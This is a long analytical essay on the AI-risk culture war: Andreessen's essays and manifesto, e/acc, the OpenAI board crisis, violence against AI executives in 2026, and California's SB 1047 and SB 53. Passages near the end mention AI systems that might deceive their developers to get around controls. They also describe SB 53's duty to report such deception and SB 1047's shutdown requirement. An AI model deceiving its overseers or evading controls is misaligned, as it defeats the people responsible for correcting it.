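Andreessen published his first essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), on 6 June 2023. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Much of the essay lists the benefits he expected from AI, such as a patient tutor for every child, faster science and higher wages. It then tries to explain why people were afraid of AI.

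Andreessen borrowed an idea from economics about American Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold alcohol illegally. Economists use the pair to explain why regulation so often suits the businesses it was meant to restrain, since the believers make the moral case and the profiteers get the rules they want. Andreessen's modern example was the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew even bigger. In AI, he thought, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared catastrophe, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

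This argument is about the effects of regulation, and it can be right even if AI is dangerous. Andreessen accepted that the Baptists might be right and that attacking people's motives was not enough. His main argument about the danger itself was that AI is mathematics and code, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. That does not answer Yudkowsky, who had written in TIME that the danger depended only on machines pursuing outcomes very effectively, whether or not they were conscious. Andreessen made a stronger argument when he asked what evidence could show the theory to be false, and how anyone would know that a dangerous point was near. Yudkowsky had admitted that nobody could calculate such thresholds in advance.

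Andreessen then questioned his opponents' motives after all. He wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult whose believers wanted restrictions up to and including "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He linked to the TIME article. He later quoted a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a dramatic event will transform the world, and added bracketed examples of his own, including "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had denied proposing such strikes more than two months before Andreessen wrote this.

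The essayist Alan Jacobs, who published Andreessen's essay with his own notes in the margin, pointed out that Andreessen presented Yudkowsky's position as typical of AI's critics, although Yudkowsky was, in Jacobs's words, "about as out-there as you can get". Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he was not defending the safety camp.

Others also oversimplified Andreessen's own argument. The newsletter Disconnect said he blamed fears about AI on "opportunists", or on "thought police" who are "paid to be doomers". All three phrases are his, but he used them in separate passages. The opportunists were chief executives, the thought police were people who wanted to restrict what chatbots could say, and the paid doomers were safety experts, risk researchers and ethicists. The summary left out the Baptists, whom he considered sincere. It also left out the one risk he agreed with,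 that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, which is among the safety camp's main worries.

Disconnect also mentioned that AI enthusiasm would raise the value of Andreessen's own investments. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to a profile in TIME. If a salary makes a safety researcher a bootlegger, a portfolio of AI companies should make an investor one too, though neither financial interest determines who is right about the technology.

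### The list of enemies

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a list of more than a hundred short statements of belief about growth, markets and energy. Near the end he wrote "We have enemies" and said they were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He wrote that many of its ideas came from communism.

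Andreessen's list put existential risk, the safety camp's central concern, in the same campaign as "tech ethics", although safety advocates and ethicists were then attacking each other. In June he had already listed safety experts and ethicists as members of a single profession. He had also wrongly described worry about hate speech and bias as an offshoot of worry about killer machines, and "AI alignment" as the newer group's term. AI ethics grew up separately, and alignment was the safety camp's own word for getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. As an investor who opposed restrictions, Andreessen had little reason to care whether people justified them by bias or by the risk of extinction.

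This common opponent did not reconcile the two camps. Critics such as Torres still grouped the safety advocates with the accelerationists, and Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, in Citation Needed, criticized effective altruism and e/acc together.

VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* turned the manifesto's enemy ideas into people, with a subheading about enemies such as "‘Trust and Safety’ and ‘Tech Ethics’ teams". Andreessen had not mentioned teams, though people who worked on them could reasonably have felt included. He also attacked credentialed experts as delusional and unaccountable, and described people captured by the bad ideas as full of resentment and rage, which made his distinction between people and ideas hard to take seriously.

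The other short version was 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. Andreessen had written that slowing AI would cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". The headline applied that phrase to regulation instead of the deaths. This goes beyond his words, since some rules might not slow AI, but it is a smaller change than the one he had made to Yudkowsky's article. Calling the deaths murder also suggests that someone is guilty of it.

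Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) also found the list a mistake, arguing that Andreessen's passage on the medical benefits of AI would have made a powerful case if he had stopped there. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Andreessen was happy to talk to admirers, including the economics writer James Pethokoukis, who introduced *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen* by saying that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with.

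### What e/acc wrote about humanity's successors

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints". The first two are Based Beff Jezos and bayeslord, anonymous Twitter users who helped start e/acc.

The movement began in May 2022, and Jezos later admitted that the first announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement attracted technology figures including Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some supporters added "e/acc" to their online names.

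In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory of effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from a hypothesis in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and disperse it. In their view, life does this and intelligence does it better. They also considered a market economy a form of intelligence, because it moves resources toward whatever uses them well. They argued that governments cannot steer anything so complicated and should let it adapt, and that people should go along with the "will of the universe" and help build larger and smarter civilizations.

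"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" caused controversy with a passage near the end, which states that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some in the movement, including Jezos, believed that minds would have to move into machines to spread to the stars. They worried that a civilization that insisted on the human form would stagnate, but they did not call for anyone's death.

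The reasoning has a gap, because a tendency in nature does not establish what we should want. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe has other uses for the patient's nitrogen.

In November 2023 Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) summarized the accelerationist movement's aim as the "replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". A few weeks later the safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) that Beff Jezos supported things he thought would probably kill everyone and was fine with that. Mowshowitz added that only a small minority of people with the e/acc label, perhaps 15%, endorsed this view when surveyed. Palladium's summary included no such figure.

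Several of Mowshowitz's readers objected, quoting the notes to show that Jezos wanted more conscious life. One reported that Jezos did not expect AI to wipe out humanity, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. On this reading, he trusts markets to keep AI friendly, which may be a serious mistake but is different from wanting people dead. Another commenter said the tone of the whole debate was why someone could spend so long on an opponent and still not know his position.

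Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who had founded an AI hardware company. An expert had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon, and Verdon confirmed that they were the same person (*Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*). Mowshowitz condemned the unmasking as strongly as anyone, although he thought he might die as a result of Verdon's policies.

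Andreessen's praise for Jezos also obscured a disagreement between them. In his manifesto, Andreessen insisted that people would always be the masters of technology and that the "techno-capital machine" was not anti-human. Jezos's notes contain no such promise. An opponent could use Jezos to make Andreessen look indifferent to human survival, as Andreessen had used Yudkowsky to make ordinary safety researchers look eager for war.

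### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, who had served on the board of a leading effective altruist charity. They gave the public almost no explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and Altman had his job back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

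The directors did not explain their decision, so others offered explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Supporters of e/acc celebrated Altman's return as a victory over the "decels", their hostile name for people who want to slow AI down. In the New York Times, Kevin Roose wrote that "Team Capitalism" had beaten "Team Leviathan". Mowshowitz complained in December that accelerationists kept misdescribing what had happened, and that since the crisis people increasingly asked only whose side someone was on.

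Altman was an odd champion for e/acc, since he had signed the extinction statement less than six months earlier. There was also early evidence against the view that he was fired over safety. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days between Altman's dismissal and return, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Later accounts mostly agree with Shear. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's firing and attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI's new board had commissioned the investigation and published only a summary. But in May Toner, who had reason to dispute the new board's version, also described a loss of trust. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had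 not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had tried to push her off the board by misleading other directors.

Sutskever's account came out in 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not known as an effective altruist.

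Safety did play some part. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and the directors had good reason to mind, because their legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. In these accounts, though, they were deciding whether they could believe their chief executive, not how fast OpenAI should build. People who told the popular story had inferred the directors' reasons from their friends and former employers, the same kind of inference that critics of AI ethics and of longtermism had made earlier that year.

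### Do extremists help the moderates?

Some activists think extremists help a movement by making everyone else in it look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. On this theory, Yudkowsky's article should have made a six-month pause look modest. The opposite theory is that extremists discredit the whole movement, and ethicists and accelerationists who quote them usually hope they will.

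In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the two theories in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group in the movement, along with a description of a second group. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, because the contrast made the moderates seem less radical and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

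Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This was a correlation, since the researchers could not randomly choose who heard about the protest.

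In other experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out. The two findings are compatible because an outsider can turn against people who block a road and, by comparison, think better of people who write to their representatives.

Neither finding gives much reason to think the airstrike passage helped the safety camp. Yudkowsky's aims were radical, but tactics were what mattered in the experiments, and his tactic was to write a magazine article. Participants also read about two separate groups and could easily tell them apart, a distinction that nutpicking removes. A reader who learned of the safety camp from Andreessen's essay would have heard of one movement, whose position was "already calling for physical violence", and would have had no moderate group to prefer.

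The same reasoning applies to e/acc. Andreessen might have looked moderate beside Jezos if he had kept his distance, but he called Jezos a patron saint. Mowshowitz thought the movement's habit of dividing people into accelerationists and decels was almost designed to produce a backlash, because most of the public would side with the decels.

### From the passage to the attacks of 2026

Yudkowsky repeated the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, which argued that governments should be ready to enforce an international ban by force if diplomacy failed. Events would soon put the two predictions from 2023 to a harder test, that talk of catastrophe would lead to violence and that false accusations of violence would encourage it.

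In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence, and the man had announced he was no longer a member.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a Texas man who had checked into a hotel in the city four days earlier. In June investigators were looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel for him and might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash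 Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). In July a court set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard someone was going to kill one of the company's top executives. He said he had come to give a warning, and the police did not arrest him. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin the children of its staff because he believed the company had stolen from him.

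In a blog post after the attack, Altman suggested that an "incendiary" article about him, published a few days earlier, was part of the explanation. He wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and asked for calmer rhetoric. Accelerationists blamed the "doomers", and campaigners for a pause condemned the attack. Ellis and colleagues connected the threats to growing public opposition to AI and the changes it is bringing. The threat against the children of Anthropic's staff fits that explanation better than one based on safety rhetoric, because the man's complaint was about theft.

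An attack on a private house is also the kind of unlawful violence that Yudkowsky had condemned in his note of 30 March 2023. The note helps show what he advocated, but not what his words may have led someone else to do. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may not care who has the legal authority to stop it. That belief is much more common in the safety camp than support for the airstrike proposal, and nobody can state it in a way that rules out a violent response from every reader. Safety advocates can still condemn private violence every time and explain why it would not work. Accelerationists can stop telling the public that a proposal for a treaty is a call to attack people, a mistake that Yudkowsky feared a violent reader might believe.

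Andreessen's charge that AI risk is a cult has also lasted. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Eight days later the software engineer Ian Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long attack on the community around Yudkowsky, with chapters called "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". He accused the community of producing salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and asked whether its alumni deserved public trust on AI. That question is reasonable for anyone about to give those alumni a role in government, but it has no bearing on whether Coxon's former colleagues are right about the danger, and most of them do not belong to the community Duncan describes.

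## California's SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

The quarrel moved into California's legislature in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and its opponents included Andreessen's firm and Garry Tan's Y Combinator. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Fortune (2024) that summer, and he compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. They still argued about the future, but they also argued about the text of a public bill, so anyone could check many of their claims by reading it.

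### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered an AI model if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, adapting it through further training, also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10²⁶ calculations as of July 2024.

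The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted as well. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

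The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to publish the protocol with redactions, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model.

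Only the Attorney General could sue developers for breaking these safety rules, though people harmed by a model could still sue under existing law. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages or a court order to stop a violation.

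### How the bill changed in 2024

Opponents often described a version of the bill that Wiener had already changed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, for example, objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The complaint concerned an optional "limited duty exemption", which excused developers from some duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in mid-2024 removed the exemption.

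The largest changes came on 15 August. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He limited fines to violations that caused harm or imminent danger. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

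Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, worrying mainly that the new division would write rigid rules and punish companies before any harm had happened. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He still objected to the short deadline for reporting incidents and to whistleblower protections that the company thought people could abuse. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had realized too late how much it mattered to spare companies needless burdens. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters and Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents.

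### Could developers have gone to prison?

Y Combinator organized a letter in which dozens of start-up founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Andreessen Horowitz), called this "absolutely untrue". He explained that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

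Wiener was right about this, but other opponents took up the claim and expanded it. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* imagined an attacker who uses a chatbot to polish the English of a fraudulent email. It suggested that the AI company might then face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But perjury depends on what a company swore to the state, so a customer's crime would not make an honest statement perjury.

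Critics had a better objection to the perjury clause. In a reply to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that company officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody knew how to estimate. Lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents useless. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* asked how developers could swear that they had adequate protections when leading researchers disagreed about what those were. These are good reasons not to use perjury to enforce scientific judgments. The clause was gone two weeks after the reply, though existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied.

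Wiener's letter, too, contained an error. It said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The bill at that time let the state go to court before a catastrophe, and even after the August amendments, Anthropic still worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

### Start-ups and companies leaving California

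Wiener also wrote that the bill did not apply to start-ups. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig wrote more accurately in a letter that the threshold was out of reach "for all but the largest startups". Andreessen Horowitz answered that many young AI companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, and a company may spend what it raises on several models, salaries and failed experiments.

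The firm also warned that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the final text, someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not have counted as a developer or had any duties. Small companies could still have suffered if a large developer had withdrawn a model they relied on.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a company could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener wrote that it covered any developer that did business in the state, so moving to Texas would not exempt a company. Andreessen Horowitz replied, correctly, that the bill contained no such rule. The final text defines a developer by the model it trains and does not mention business in California. The firm argued that courts would therefore not apply the law to companies elsewhere, while Wiener expected it to work like the state's privacy law, which covers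 companies based outside California. A court would probably have had to decide.

### Would the bill have ended open models?

A company releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, so that anyone can download and modify it. Critics argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would effectively ban such models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The bill's final text required a shutdown only of models and copies "controlled by a developer", so this part of the criticism was wrong.

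The duty of reasonable care was a more serious problem, because a developer's safeguards had to account for copies that other people had modified, including copies with the safety features removed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users, but it can't do either once it has published the weights. It would therefore have had to do more before release or accept more legal risk.

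Meta gives away its Llama models, so it had more to lose from this than most companies. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, said Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to developing and deploying AI. Training its largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took more calculations than the fine-tuning threshold but fewer than 10²⁶, so the bill would probably have applied first to one of its successors.

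Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI" in the press, argued in August 2024 that the bill would hurt universities and small companies. She thought people would hesitate to build on a program if its original developer could shut it down. The final text does not support that fear, but she was right that universities depend on models they cannot afford to train. If Meta had decided releasing its best model was too risky, academics would have lost access to it, even though the bill placed no requirements on them.

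Lovely's *Lies and deception* describes how such claims gained authority. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and several members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members. Lovely, who supports the bill, says that Li's and the members' claims were false and that OpenAI's letter contained few arguments of its own. A legislator who counted the famous names would have seen several objections where there were only one or two.

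### Was a catastrophe near?

The claims of the bill's supporters were harder to check. In their August 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They wrote that without proper precautions some catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades", and that rejecting the bill would look even more mistaken within a year, when more capable systems arrived. Amodei thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

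These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do. In June 2025, experts appointed by Newsom reported that AI companies' own testing showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories", a phrase quoted in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. This supports the professors' view of how fast the technology was moving. It is weaker evidence that a disaster was likely without the bill, or that the bill would have prevented one.

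Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because building a bioweapon or attacking a power grid was already a crime. Those laws punish the attacker, but the bill targeted a company that had made the attack easier and could have taken precautions. Such a law would probably deter a company with a large fortune to lose, even if it might do little to deter a terrorist willing to cause mass casualties.

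### Why ethics researchers divided

People concerned with AI ethics took no common position on SB 1047. The youth group Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, began with a cause typical of AI ethicists. It was founded in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms.

Supporters of open models were more doubtful. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in August that responsibility should be "tailored and proportionate" to each company's ability to cause or prevent harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also objected. Her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) drew on research about open models by Sayash Kapoor, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, and his colleagues.

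SB 1047 brought two of the ethicists' aims into conflict. They wanted enforceable rules for powerful companies, and the bill offered audits, published safety plans and a state-funded computing cluster for researchers. They also wanted to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, and many of them thought open models were the best way to do that.

SB 1047 left out the harms that AI ethicists studied most. Its whistleblower rules would have let an employee go to the Attorney General about a model that might help someone build a nerve agent, but they would not have helped Timnit Gebru in 2020, because none of the problems in the *Stochastic Parrots* paper was a critical harm under the bill.

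### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. In September Newsom told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. He vetoed it on September 29.

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the thresholds. He thought a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether someone used a system in a high-risk setting or for important decisions, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence that could keep pace with the technology.

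Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the accelerationists' view that there was no problem to solve. He did not repeat the claims about prison or a ban on open models.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembled the argument ethicists had made since 2023 that harm depends on how people use a system. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on specific, known risks of AI. His veto gave the safety bill's most powerful opponents the outcome they wanted, partly for reasons that came from AI ethics.

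Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

### The expert report

Newsom asked three people to lead a group on how California should regulate the most advanced models: Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's report, published in June 2025, took the concerns of SB 1047's supporters seriously, though they had some reason to expect it to oppose regulation.

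The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes the experts' report at length. The experts wanted lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. They thought no single threshold was good enough, and wanted the state to be able to change both what it measured and the cutoff. They recommended that companies disclose how they assess risks, comparing AI companies to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer. They also recommended that developers be required to report serious incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. They warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get around oversight, which is one of the safety camp's oldest fears.

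### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener used the report to support a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), differs from the earlier bill on almost every substantive point.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning |
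| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year; others have lighter duties |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous AI, $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company decides the standard, publishes the plan and must follow it |
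| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown ability | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Fines | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
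| Enforcement of safety duties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks |
| Computing providers | Must identify large customers | No duties |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency, by regulation | The Legislature, on a state department's advice |

The main change is who decides what is safe enough. Under SB 1047 a court could have found that a company had followed its own plan and still failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 53 a company may write a weak plan, but it breaks the law if it departs from the plan or misleads the public about it. Journalists, customers and rivals can read the plan and complain, but the state cannot fine a company simply for accepting too much risk.

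SB 53 adds a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. They must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The public can report incidents too.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain why he signed SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold, leaves out small and specialized models, and takes no account of whether a system makes important decisions. It is also harder to adapt, because only the Legislature can change its thresholds. But its duties and penalties are much lighter, and he may also have felt safer signing a bill that his own experts supported.

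### Did the fight kill a good bill or improve it?

Supporters of SB 1047 have a good case that the escalating quarrel defeated a workable bill. By September 2024 Wiener had removed the provisions that had caused the most alarm, both houses had passed the bill, and Anthropic, which would have had to obey it, thought the burden was manageable. Critics still treated it as reckless. The law that replaced it came a year later, without the audits or the duty of reasonable care.

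On the other reading, the fight produced a narrower law that more people could accept. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded support for SB 53 from a large coalition of civil society, labor and safety groups, and from Anthropic, which had only weighed the costs and benefits of SB 1047. The Assembly cast 7 votes against SB 53, down from 16 against SB 1047. Wiener also had a report he could cite to people who had dismissed his first bill as science fiction.

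The change of heart was limited, however. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), close to the 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047 the year before. Two industry groups still opposed SB 53, and three more opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. OpenAI told Newsom that AI labs should have to meet only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate the Constitution, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. These general objections to state laws soon led to a fight over federal preemption.

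The 2024 quarrel does not explain everything missing from SB 53. In the summer of 2025 the new bill still required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Wiener gave up both in September 2025 to address the remaining opponents' objections, after a much calmer debate. Companies protecting their interests would probably have weakened any bill, however polite the debate.

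The quarrel may have done more damage to the discussion of open models, the hardest question in the bill. Developers that publish their models' weights can't control the copies, so they need to know how much care the law expects of them. The bill's "reasonable care" standard left much of that to the courts. In July 2024 Wiener complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. Anthropic did propose amendments, and by its own account the Legislature adopted many of them within weeks.

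## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Preemption means a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Many of the companies and investors that fought California's bills wanted it, because one act of Congress could spare them fights in fifty legislatures. In May 2025 House Republicans added a preemption provision to President Trump's main budget bill, although Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state ones.

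### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on state AI laws at the end of a 26-hour session, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last phrase covered software that screens tenants or job applicants, the main concern of AI ethics. States could still have enforced laws that applied to everyone, such as those against fraud. The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

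Supporters of preemption argued that companies could not follow dozens of conflicting state laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed. A start-up with ten employees can't hire lawyers in every state, as a large company can. Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published a list of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee’s AI*, in which the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, said that states like California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death".

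Cruz, a Texas Republican, had to change the text for the Senate, where a budget bill can pass with a simple majority only if its provisions affect federal money. He therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. A state that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). A state willing to give up the money could have kept its laws.

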